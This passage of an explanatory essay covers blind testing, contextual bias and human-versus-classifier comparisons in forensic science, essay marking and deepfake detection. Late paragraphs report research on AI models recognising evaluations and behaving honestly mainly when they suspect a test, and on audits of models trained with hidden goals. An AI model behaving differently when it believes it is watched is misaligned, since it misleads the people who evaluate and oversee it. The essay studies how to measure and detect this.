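3. If they use more than one gun, they usually mark the bullets and cartridge cases in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, so that they can later tell which gun fired each one.
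4. They package the evidence as the police would, but keep it out of the national ballistics database.
5. One examiner works on the case and a second checks the conclusions, as in any other case. A manager then compares the result with the records.

The examiners know that some cases are mock cases, but not which ones. The laboratory aims for mock cases to equal about 5% of its normal monthly output, or roughly one a month since mid-2018.

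By June 2021, 11 examiners had completed 51 mock cases and made 570 determinations. Neuman and colleagues excluded 12 bullet comparisons because the ink had rubbed off or nobody had applied it. Another 29 determinations concerned fragments and other items unsuitable for comparison, and the examiners recognised all of these as unsuitable. The remaining 529 comparisons had a definite correct answer.

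| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 267 | 119 | 0 | 386 |
| Different guns | 0 | 106 | 37 | 143 |

The laboratory recorded no unsatisfactory results, though it counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory when the marks justify it. Neuman and colleagues report that 40.3% of comparisons with a definite correct answer (225 of 558) were judged inconclusive. The total includes 29 unsuitable items, and without them the rate is 42.5%. The laboratory deliberately made many of the mock cases difficult, so the inconclusive rate in its real cases may be lower.

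The examiners made no false identifications, which is encouraging, but they gave definite answers on only 37 of the different-gun pairs. The upper bound on the false-positive rate among definite answers is therefore 3/37, or about 8%. The true bound is higher, because the same bullet could appear in several comparisons.

The results for bullets alone are even less informative. The examiners eliminated 13 of 72 pairs from different guns, always because of class characteristics, and called the other 59 inconclusive. They never used the fine marks on a bullet to rule out a gun, which was the only way to get the hard items on the CTS test right. In the blind tests, Houston's examiners therefore avoided false identifications of bullets mostly by calling comparisons inconclusive.

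According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, the laboratory runs blind tests in six disciplines and didn't need a substantial budget increase. Smaller laboratories without a separate quality division would find blind testing harder.

### How people behave when they know

Houston's examiners sometimes realised that a case was a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* describes how the laboratory's head, Peter Stout, gave a gift card to anyone who spotted a test and collected a dollar from anyone who wrongly suspected that a real case was one. One examiner noticed that a gun smelled too old for the supposed crime.

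*The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), by Nicholas Scurich, Stout and others, compares the cases that examiners had recognised as tests with those they hadn't. The Hawthorne effect is the tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is studying them. According to Undark, examiners who had realised they were taking a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". If examiners also abstain more in black-box studies, the error rates from those studies may be too low.

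Max Guyll, who led the cartridge-case study of 228 examiners, told Undark that several issues prevent drawing firm conclusions from the Houston data, but wouldn't discuss them on the record. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist who sat on AFTE's committee, objected to comparing national studies with tests in a single laboratory. Stout himself warned that the programme's purpose was quality control and that it involved few people.

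Their caution seems justified, since only three of the 11 examiners spotted tests. Those three may have been more cautious than their colleagues. The mock cases they spotted may also have been unusual in ways that made the comparison harder. A better experiment would pick half the mock cases at random and tell the examiner that those are tests.

The journal's editor told Undark that the journal had opened an investigation because of concerns about the paper. The investigation was still open in March 2026, so the 43.5% figure is best treated as disputed.

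In the 2023 bullet test, being tested seems to have pushed some examiners in the opposite direction, from "inconclusive" to a false identification. What examiners thought they would be marked on may explain the difference. Houston accepted a justified "inconclusive", while some CTS participants thought it would count against them.

People looking for deepfakes also respond to what they think a test contains. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed people five videos. Without a warning, 32.9% of those whose set included a deepfake noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. Of the other participants, who were warned that at least one of the five was a deepfake, 21.6% selected only the deepfake, and the rest selected at least one genuine video.

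Choosing one of the five videos at random would succeed 20% of the time, so the warning apparently did little to help people find the fake. The percentages with and without the warning measure different things and aren't directly comparable. The warned participants had been told that a fake was present, so they had a reason to pick a video even if all five looked genuine. The examiners who assumed that one of the bullets must match reasoned similarly. An announced test of newsroom staff should therefore include some sets with no fakes, and the staff should know that this is possible.

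### A blind test for a university or newsroom

Suppose a university gives its teachers a classifier's score for each essay, and the teachers decide which essays to refer to a disciplinary panel. An office outside the teaching departments could test this process blind by submitting mock essays under invented names. This would work best in large courses with anonymous marking, since a teacher with 12 students would notice an extra one.

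The human essays could come from volunteers who write under supervision, and the AI-assisted ones from volunteers who use chatbots as they normally would and save the full record. Before submitting anything, the office would write down how the university's rules classify each essay, including those with mixed authorship. Coursework from before ChatGPT would be easier to obtain, but a plagiarism checker might already hold a copy and reveal the test. The office would have to keep these essays out of that check, much as Houston keeps mock evidence out of the ballistics database.

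Teachers should know that the programme exists, and the office should stop each mock case before it reaches a real hearing. The office should also record which essays teachers suspected of being tests and report the results for those essays separately.

A blind test is an inefficient way to measure the classifier's own error rate, because the university can run the classifier on thousands of old essays at little cost. The blind test shows whether teachers correct the classifier's mistakes or add their own. The rate of false referrals among human-written essays is

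false-referral rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

where f is the share of human essays that the classifier flags, a is the share of those flagged essays that teachers refer to the panel, and b is the share of unflagged human essays that they refer anyway.

If f is 1%, 400 randomly chosen human essays would include only about four false flags, too few to estimate a reliably. The office could instead run the classifier on 10,000 old essays, which would give about 100 false flags, and submit 50 of those along with 350 unflagged essays. Suppose teachers refer 20 of the 50 flagged essays and none of the others. Then a is 0.4, and the estimated false-referral rate is 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.4%.

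But b could be as high as 3/350, or about 0.9%, even if the teachers' decisions are independent. That would add more to the rate than the classifier's mistakes do. The university would therefore need many more unflagged essays to rule out a serious problem with teachers who accuse students because an essay "sounds like ChatGPT". It would also need many different teachers, since a few suspicious ones could make most of the false referrals.

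A newsroom could likewise send its verification desk mock videos that appear to come from members of the public. Staff from another department could film the genuine ones on ordinary phones and make the fakes with the consent of the people shown. Both kinds should go through the same messaging apps, so that poor quality doesn't give the fakes away. Journalists often check a video by contacting the sender, so each mock sender would need a working phone number and a believable story. An editor outside the desk would have to know about every test and be able to stop publication.

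If the desk received one test video a week, half of them genuine, it would see 26 genuine videos a year. Even if it wrongly rejected none of them, the upper bound on its false-positive rate would be about 11%. A single newsroom could discover a serious weakness this way, but several would have to pool their results to show that errors are rare.

### Software and models under test

Announcing a test doesn't change how a classifier runs, but its developer can tune it to a known benchmark. Retraining a detector on realistic material is sensible, but a high score on more material from the same source doesn't show how well it will do on other material. For example, the audio detector that Li and colleagues trained on one collection of social media speech did badly on another.

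Testers therefore need items that the developer hasn't seen. Practice material like NIST's challenge kit can't serve as the final test, because developers can tune to it too. With an online detector, testers should submit the items through an ordinary customer account, so that the company can't give those items special treatment. The company may keep whatever they upload, so they should replace the items before the next test.

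An AI model being tested for deception may recognise the test and behave differently, which makes it more like an examiner than a classifier. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has since become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

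If a model behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test, researchers will collect few lies and can't properly measure how many a detector misses. They could check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and compare those cases with the rest. That comparison would have the same weakness as Houston's, because the scenarios that made the model suspicious probably differ in other ways too.

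Researchers can better determine whether recognising a test changes behaviour when the subject is a model rather than an examiner, because they can run the same scenario many times and add a hint that it is a test to a random half of the runs. If the model lies less often when it sees the hint, recognising a test changes its behaviour. If the hint makes no difference, the model may be unaffected by tests, or it may have recognised the test without the hint.

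## Contextual bias and blind verification

In the 2023 bullet test, a colleague who already knew an examiner's conclusion checked it and agreed, but the conclusion was a false identification. The colleague might have made the same mistake without knowing the examiner's answer. But knowing someone else's answer, a suspect's criminal record or a detector's score can change how people see ambiguous evidence. Forensic scientists call this shift in judgement contextual bias if the information is irrelevant to the examination.

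### Relevant and irrelevant context

Examiners need some background. A fingerprint from a curved surface may look distorted, so the examiner should know about the curve. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test for which information belongs in the examination. Let E be what the examiner observes, H the hypothesis that two items have the same source, A the hypothesis that they don't, and CI some contextual information. The information is irrelevant to the task if

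p(E | H, CI) = p(E | H) and p(E | A, CI) = p(E | A)

A confession doesn't change what anyone's fingerprints look like, so it is irrelevant to comparing them, however much it matters to the trial. In Bayes' rule, it belongs in the prior odds, not the likelihood ratio. If it also influences the examiner, the jury counts it twice, once as a confession and again as part of a fingerprint match that seems to confirm it.

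When a teacher judges whether a student or an AI wrote an essay, the student's still learning English is relevant because learners are more likely to write plain, predictable prose. A previous cheating offence is irrelevant to reading the text, though a disciplinary panel might consider it. A classifier's score is harder to categorize because it is evidence about the same text. The panel may want to use it, but a teacher who has seen the score can't give the panel an independent opinion.

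### The Mayfield error

In March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched for it in a database covering more than 47 million people. On 19 March, an examiner identified it as the print of Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match and a unit chief agreed. The Spanish police reported in April that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. He spent two weeks in detention before the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud.

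The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) found that the error began with an extraordinary resemblance between the print and Mayfield's, with as many as ten corresponding features. A database search makes such coincidences more likely, because it picks out the most similar prints whether or not the right person is in the database. A certification board member told investigators that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications in 14 years, all but one after a computer search.

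The examiner then let Mayfield's print influence how he read the one from Madrid. Before the search, he had marked seven features of the Madrid print. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of them to fit it better. Daoud's print later showed that four of those five had been right the first time. The Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. The remedy is to record the features of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's, which the FBI didn't require.

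The examiners didn't know that Mayfield was a Muslim when they made the identification, although Dror and colleagues, whose experiment is described below, place the error in a climate of suspicion towards Muslims. The examiners later learned his religion and that he had represented a convicted terrorist, and the Inspector General concluded that this knowledge probably made them less willing to reconsider.

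It is less clear whether knowing the first examiner's answer misled the second, who refused to be interviewed and had left no notes. The Inspector General found insufficient evidence that the verification procedure was to blame, partly because an outside expert appointed by the court made the same mistake. That expert was under no pressure from FBI colleagues, but he knew their answer and later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so his error doesn't rule out the influence of knowing an earlier answer. The unit chief admitted that knowing the earlier conclusions had biased his own review. He also said he hadn't had to settle any disagreements between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, a period in which his unit made thousands of identifications.

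### Experts who contradicted themselves

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) used the Mayfield case to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. For each expert, they found a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then showed each participant the old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case, and asked for a verdict based only on the prints. The participants had agreed to be tested covertly at some point that year but didn't know this was the test.

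Only one expert still called the pair a match. Three called it a definite non-match, and one said there wasn't enough information to decide.

With five participants, the 95% confidence interval for the share of experts who would change their verdict runs from about 28% to 99%. Dror and colleagues also had no comparison group who re-examined old cases without the misleading story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. When the FBI retested fingerprint examiners after seven months, the examiners changed 10 to 15% of their conclusive answers. If each of the five experts had a 15% chance of changing their verdict, four or more would do so about 0.2% of the time. The gap in Dror's study was longer, at five years, but ordinary inconsistency is still an unlikely explanation for the results.

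The story was also unusually strong because it effectively gave the experts the answer. It biased them against declaring a match, so despite the paper's title, the experiment produced missed identifications but no false ones.

Milder information seems to have a smaller effect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes a follow-up by Dror and Charlton in which examiners heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. These examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements, not much more than the FBI's examiners changed without any such information.

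### Stronger evidence from other disciplines

Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror ran a larger experiment in 2021 with 53 digital forensic examiners, the kind of specialist a court might ask about a suspected deepfake. The examiners came from eight countries, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. All looked for the same 11 traces of evidence, but some received background suggesting guilt, others received background suggesting innocence, and a control group received neither. Examiners who expected innocence found the fewest traces and those who expected guilt found the most, as The Justice Gap reports. Different people worked on the same material at the same time, so the result can't be due to examiners changing their minds over the years. Examiners with the same background information also often disagreed, so context was only one source of error.

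*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. This suggests the problem isn't limited to fingerprints, although the number of studies doesn't show how large the bias is. Stewart and Kukucka note that the bias tends to be stronger when the evidence is difficult or ambiguous. Short essays in plain prose and heavily compressed videos are both ambiguous evidence.

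### What a second examiner adds

In verification, a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. The second examiner can ordinarily see that conclusion and often the notes behind it, but in blind verification the laboratory hides both. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes how the Houston laboratory does this for some firearms cases. A manager compares the two results before the examiners discuss them.

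Researchers in Europe compared the two procedures in real firearms cases. The North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services summarises the results. Second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions when they were blind to them and 12.5% when they weren't. The odds of disagreement were therefore about five times higher under blind conditions:

(0.423 / 0.577) / (0.125 / 0.875) ≈ 5.1

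If the two sets of cases were comparable, ordinary verification hid about 70% of the disagreements that independent examination would have revealed. These disagreements were about how strong the evidence was, so many may have been small. The odds that an examiner's proposed conclusion became the final one were also about 2.5 times higher for higher-status examiners.

The study can't show which examiner was right, because nobody knew which gun had fired the bullets. The disagreement rate would be the same whether the first examiner was always right and the second wrong 42% of the time, or the reverse. More disagreement is good evidence that the second opinion was more independent, but not that the final reports were more accurate.

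Studies with known answers give a better estimate of how many errors blind verification would catch. Ulery and colleagues estimated that an independent second fingerprint examiner would disagree with 81% of false negatives and corroborate the other 19%. If the two examiners' mistakes were unrelated, the second would miss only about 7.5% of these matches, the false-negative rate in the main FBI study. Examiners evidently tend to miss the same difficult matches, even when neither knows the other's conclusion.

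Scurich and Albright call non-blind verification "worse than ineffective" because it can make one opinion look like two. In a 2024 Rhode Island case they cite, three examiners declared a match that the guns' basic design made impossible. Their criticism may go too far, since non-blind examiners in the European study still disputed one conclusion in eight, and a colleague who reads the notes can catch a mistake. But courts shouldn't treat agreement from a non-blind verifier as independent confirmation. In *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, 72.4% of examiners reported that verifiers "rarely" disagreed with them and 22.4% reported that they "never" did, which could reflect either excellent work or weak checks.

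Bauge, Ryser and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the scope of peer review in digital Forensics*, surveyed 113 practitioners and managers in Norway and the UK. They found that peer review in digital forensics tended to stop at reading the report, so the second examiner may not examine the evidence.

### A detector's score as context

A teacher who sees a score of "98% AI" before reading the essay is in the same position as the second FBI examiner. Ordinary features, such as tidy paragraphs or a repeated phrase, can start to look like signs of a chatbot. If the teacher then agrees with the score, a panel can't tell whether the essay or the score persuaded the teacher.

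Fingerprint examiners have shown this kind of deference to software. In an experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, researchers ran database searches and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top of the list and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Stewart and Kukucka tested a similar effect with 149 members of the public, who compared a robber's face with three faces that a program had supposedly picked out. All three people were presumably innocent. The program's "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 were assigned at random, but participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber (4.2 out of 7, against 3.6 and 3.2). The scores had no effect on whom participants identified, and each face got about a third of the identifications.

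In a second task, the faces came with random biographical details instead of scores. The man with a supposed record of similar crimes received 51% of the identifications, while the other two received 26% and 23%. Biographical details may therefore sway people more than scores do, but the faces were white in the first task and Black in the second, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

Labels also affect how people judge writing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred academic texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated, even when the labels were wrong. A student whose essay is falsely flagged could therefore get a lower mark even if no one accuses them of misconduct.

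People don't always defer to software. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including one on deepfakes. People switched answers only 34% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that over-reliance on automated systems appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

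None of these experiments showed a classifier's score to teachers marking essays, so the size of the effect on them is still unknown. Researchers could measure it by showing different teachers the same essays with randomly assigned scores. If they instead asked teachers to judge an essay before and after seeing a score, they would need a control group who judged it twice without one. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had 110 people judge deepfake videos and then judge them again, with corrective feedback. The participants reversed 28% of their judgements on one set and 33% on another, sometimes from right to wrong.

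Language models are also susceptible to contextual bias when they act as judges. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models choosing between passages picked the AI-generated one 54.5% of the time with no labels, 39.9% when it was correctly labelled as AI, and 65.7% when it was mislabelled as human. The study tested preference rather than detection, but a similar bias could affect a model asked to check another model's verdict on a deceptive output. The tester can easily blind the checking model by leaving the first verdict out of the prompt, then run the same case again with a false verdict included to see whether the answer changes.

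### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose two checks each wrongly flag 5% of human essays, and a university acts only when both flag the same essay. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of human essays. If the second check merely follows the first, the rate stays at 5%. In general,

P(both wrong) = P(first wrong) × P(second wrong | first wrong)

Contextual bias raises the last term, which can also be high when each check is run without the other's result. Suppose two classifiers each wrongly flag 1% of human-written essays by 90% of students and 41% of those by the other 10%, perhaps because those students write very plain English. Each classifier's false-positive rate still averages 5%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both wrongly flag 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.7%, of human-written essays. That is nearly seven times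 the rate for fully independent checks, and more than 99% of the students wrongly flagged by both classifiers belong to the smaller group.

The table assumes that each check catches 90% of AI essays and that AI wrote 10% of all the essays.

| Second check | Human essays flagged twice | AI essays flagged twice | Share of double flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.25% | 81% | 97% |
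| Fails on the same group of writers | 1.7% | 81% | 84% |
| Follows the first | 5% | 90% | 67% |

If a panel treats a second checker who follows the first as independent, it will think the accusation is 97% likely to be right when the true figure is 67%. Even when the checks are independent, requiring two flags lets more AI essays through than requiring one.

Two classifiers can easily resemble the middle row. Their makers may have trained them on the same public collections of human writing and on output from the same few chatbots, so both training sets may underrepresent the same kinds of writer. The classifiers may also rely on the same feature, such as how predictable the words are. Errors overlapped heavily among the seven older detectors that Liang and colleagues tested. If the errors had been independent, with an average flag rate of 61%, all seven detectors would have flagged at most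 about three of the 91 TOEFL essays (0.61⁷ × 91), but Schnell notes that all seven flagged 18.

People and software can also make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues analysed cases where the AI was wrong and one person was right, and found that a second person working independently was right only 47% of the time. If a teacher reads only flagged essays, the human-written ones among them are those the classifier rated most like AI, and they may look like AI to the teacher too. The FBI faced a similar difficulty after its database search.

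### Examine, record, then reveal

Stewart and Kukucka recommend a procedure called Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded, which researchers have already applied to deepfake images. Decision-makers avoid irrelevant information altogether, and postpone information that is relevant but likely to bias them. A university could adapt it as follows:

1. An administrator runs the classifier and keeps the scores. The teacher gets the essay, the assignment and the rules on AI use.
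2. The teacher reads the essay and records a verdict, a confidence rating and the passages that support it.
3. The administrator reveals relevant context, such as earlier drafts. The teacher may revise the verdict, but the original stays on file.
4. The administrator reveals the score, and the teacher records any further change and the reason for it.
5. Before any accusation, a second teacher repeats step 2 without knowing the score or the first verdict. The second teacher also gets some unflagged essays, so that the request itself doesn't suggest guilt.
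6. The panel sees every recorded verdict, including those that changed.

After the Mayfield case, the FBI planned to mix decoy non-matches into blind verifications, which is similar to step 5. Asking for a judgement before showing the score is also practical on a large scale. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses data from an experiment in which 5,524 people judged deepfake videos, then saw a classifier's prediction and could change their answers.

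The first four steps add little work, since teachers read the essays anyway. The second reading adds more. If a course sent 40 suspect essays and 40 decoys to second readers at 20 minutes each, the reading would take about 27 hours. A small department may also have nobody free to hold back the scores, and a newsroom with a breaking story may not have time for a second examination.

One objection to hiding context is that it throws away information that makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes Thompson's reply that irrelevant information can lead examiners to accept weaker evidence and markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person. In the earlier example of a detector with bell-curve scores, lowering the threshold from 40 to 35 raises the detection rate from 84% to 93% but nearly triples the false-positive rate, from 2.3% to 6.7%, so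 the likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 37 to 14. If a student's reputation causes a teacher to lower their standard in this way, the panel will give the verdict more weight than it deserves. The staged procedure keeps the context available for the panel to consider separately.

A better objection to staged release is that people may cling to an answer once they have written it down. Participants in Berger and colleagues' study ignored most of the correct advice that contradicted their first answer. Staged release could therefore lead teachers to trust the score too little instead of too much. This is a reason for the panel to weigh the teacher's original verdict and the score directly, rather than rely on the teacher to combine them.

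The procedure also can't hide everything. A teacher often recognises a student's work. Knowing how that student usually writes is relevant to whether they wrote the essay, but the teacher also knows the student's reputation, which is not relevant. A second reader from another course knows neither, so it is useful to have both the first reader's familiarity and the second reader's independence. Scurich and Albright add that researchers still need to establish how much blind verification improves accuracy. A university could help by including essays of known origin among the decoys.

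## Comparing human experts with classifiers

Studies differ on whether people or classifiers are better at detecting AI-generated content. In one, five freelancers matched the best commercial text detector. In another, university lecturers did only slightly better than chance. Both results can be right because the studies used different people, software and texts.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

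A study that sets people against a classifier should meet five conditions:

1. Both judge the same items, with the same information and the same possible answers. A teacher who has seen a student's drafts has evidence that a classifier lacks.
2. The items are new to both. A developer may have trained the classifier on a public test set, and a person may remember a famous deepfake.
3. The people are experts at this particular task, as shown by a separate test and not by their job titles.
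4. The software is among the best available at the time.
5. The researchers compare detection rates at the same false-positive rate.

Detectors with similar accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose a classifier catches 70% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, while a teacher catches 90% and wrongly flags 20%. If AI wrote half the essays, the classifier is right 84.5% of the time and the teacher 85%, but the teacher wrongly flags 20 times as many human essays. Researchers can account for this difference by comparing ROC curves if the human judges rated their confidence. If the judges gave only yes-or-no answers, researchers can adjust the classifier's threshold until its false-positive rate matches theirs, then compare the share of AI essays each catches.

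A 2018 study of face identification by P. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues is a good model for comparing experts with classifiers. Forensic face examiners, fingerprint examiners, students and others judged the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs, rating on a seven-point scale how sure they were that the two showed the same person. Four algorithms developed between 2015 and 2017 scored the same pairs. The face examiners did much better than the students, and the best algorithm scored above the median face examiner. If the researchers had tested only students, that algorithm would have seemed far ahead of people. The study's main weakness was that it used only 20 pairs, far too few to measure a false-positive rate of 1%.

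### Students against classifiers on faces and videos

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers with psychology undergraduates in two experiments. In the first, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them fake. In the second, 1,901 students each rated 70 ten-second videos of people talking, half of them fake. The table shows the better of the two classifiers in each experiment.

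| | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, faces | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Students, faces | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Classifier, videos | 83% | 86% | 49% |
| Students, videos | 50% | 25% | 63% |

Pehlivanoglu and colleagues suggest that motion gives people useful clues that the software can't exploit as well. That may be true, but the two experiments also used different classifiers and different kinds of fake. StyleGAN2 generated the fake faces, and earlier work had shown that the face classifier was good at finding the traces such generators leave. Most of the fake videos had swapped faces, and they came from a collection that neither video classifier had trained on. The researchers chose those classifiers to keep the test items out of the training data. The reversal may therefore have more to do with how familiar the fakes were to each classifier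 than with motion. Showing some students single frames from the same videos would help to separate the two explanations.

Neither result shows whether humans or classifiers would do better on current fakes. StyleGAN2 and the video collection both date from around 2020, and the nine detectors in *DF26* did much worse on newer generators than on older fakes. The students in this study weren't tested on newer generators, so their 63% could also be out of date.

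The students weren't experts either, though a few may have been unusually good. Their average AUC on faces was 0.53, but individual scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.92. Someone guessing on 100 real and 100 fake faces would usually score between 0.42 and 0.58, so luck can't plausibly explain a score of 0.92. The researchers didn't retest the best students on new faces, so it's unclear whether they had a lasting skill.

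### One investigator and six public tools

Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, conclude that people substantially outperform six free tools. Two investigators with law-enforcement experience in analysing images and video carried out the evaluations. However, the human score appears to come from only one of them, who judged 150 images before seeing any tool's verdict and could do nothing but zoom in. The published percentages imply these counts:

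| | Deepfakes caught (of 90) | Genuine images wrongly flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | 85 | 4 |
| FaceOnLive | 63 | 5 |
| Bitmind | 47 | 5 |
| DecopyAI | 43 | 4 |

The false-positive rates are nearly equal, so the detection rates can be compared directly, and the investigator clearly did better on these images. All three classifiers missed the ten HeyGen images, but that explains only part of the gap. On the other 80 deepfakes, FaceOnLive caught 63 and the investigator caught at least 75.

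The other three tools display features such as compression patterns, which an investigator has to interpret to reach a verdict. Rettinger and colleagues ran them on a different set of 100 images, and accuracy ranged from 69% to 78%. Those figures are for an investigator using a tool, so they aren't evidence that people beat tools. The second set of images may also have been harder, so we can't conclude that the tools made the investigator worse.

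The study is evidence that one investigator beat three free classifiers. Another investigator might do much worse, and a commercial classifier might do much better. Many of the fakes came from older generators, such as StyleGAN3 and Midjourney 6.

### Frequent ChatGPT users

The best evidence that people can detect AI text comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired native English speakers through a freelancing website and paid them $2 an article. The first five people judged the same 60 articles. Four rarely or never used language models for writing and did little better than chance. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who also did well on those articles.

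These five experienced users then judged another four sets of 60 articles, without training or feedback on their mistakes. Half of each set came from American publications such as the Associated Press and *Scientific American*. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro wrote the other half to match the titles and subtitles of the human articles. In two of the five sets, the researchers also altered the AI articles to make them harder to detect.

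| | AI articles missed (of 150) | Human articles wrongly flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five | 1 | 0 |
| Annotator 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Annotator 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Annotator 3 | 61 | 3 |
| Annotator 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Annotator 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Pangram, standard setting | 3 | 3 |
| Pangram, setting for altered text | 1 | 4 |

The majority vote of five readers made one error in 300, while Pangram made five or six, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The best individual reader, Annotator 5, made 12 errors, twice as many as Pangram on its standard setting. Five readers at $2 each cost $10 an article, while *Frontier models need only one text* puts the cost of Pangram 4.1 at about 38 cents for an average document of 751 words.

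Voting worked well partly because the five people noticed different things. Annotator 1 spotted names that chatbots overuse. "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Annotator 4 concentrated on how the article flowed, and Annotator 5 on whether quotations sounded like real speech. Across all the explanations, 53% mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar and punctuation, and 24% originality. If the five people's errors were independent, at least three would wrongly flag the same human article only about once in 900 articles. However, the test included only 150 human articles, which is enough to show only that the true rate of such errors is probably below 2%. Professional journalism may also be easier to recognise as human than a student's essay.

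An individual expert can quickly lose accuracy. Annotator 3 missed only 6 of the first 90 AI articles, but then missed 25 of the 30 written by o1-pro and all 30 of the altered o1-pro articles. This annotator had started to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both.

Nobody appears to have repeated this test with newer models, so we don't know whether frequent users can still do this in late 2026. Detection software has changed a lot since then. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge the articles, it caught 71% of the AI ones and wrongly flagged 7% of the human ones. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, about as good as Pangram 4.1. But *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of maths-heavy scientific passages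 by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed. The tie between people and Pangram on news articles in early 2025 therefore doesn't show which would do better on a physics paper now.

People without this experience do much worse. The four inexperienced annotators caught 57% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is little better than chance. They were nearly as confident as the experienced users, with an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 against 4.4.

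Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to be enough to identify AI text, and it doesn't necessarily include knowing how chatbots write. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes a test in which 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. A lecturer's flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (0.57 / 0.36). *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction did no better than chance at identifying who wrote abstracts.

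### Judging lies

There may be no group of people who detect human lies as well as frequent ChatGPT users detect AI-generated text. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* cites a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which 24,483 judges were right 54% of the time on average. They recognised 47% of lies and wrongly called 39% of true statements lies.

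*The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports that professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists did no better than novices, with both groups averaging between 53% and 55% accuracy. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* describes a further analysis of 247 samples, in which Bond and DePaulo found that individuals hardly differed in their ability to detect deception. Combining the judgments of people who all have so little skill would help much less than combining those of Russell and colleagues' annotators.

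These results probably apply to someone who reads one chatbot answer and decides whether it "sounds honest". They apply less well to an auditor who can question a model thousands of times, read its reasoning and inspect its activations.

### Searching models for planted problems

In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to have a hidden goal or bad behaviour, and another person, team or program tries to find it. The planted problem serves as the ground truth, though the earlier doubts about what such models really believe still apply. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise from early 2025 in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden goal.

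Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) tested an automated investigator on the same challenge. The investigator succeeded in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when the company ran many attempts in parallel and pooled their findings. People seem to have done better, but only four teams took part, so the true human success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The company had also used this challenge while developing the investigator, which may therefore succeed less often on a new model.

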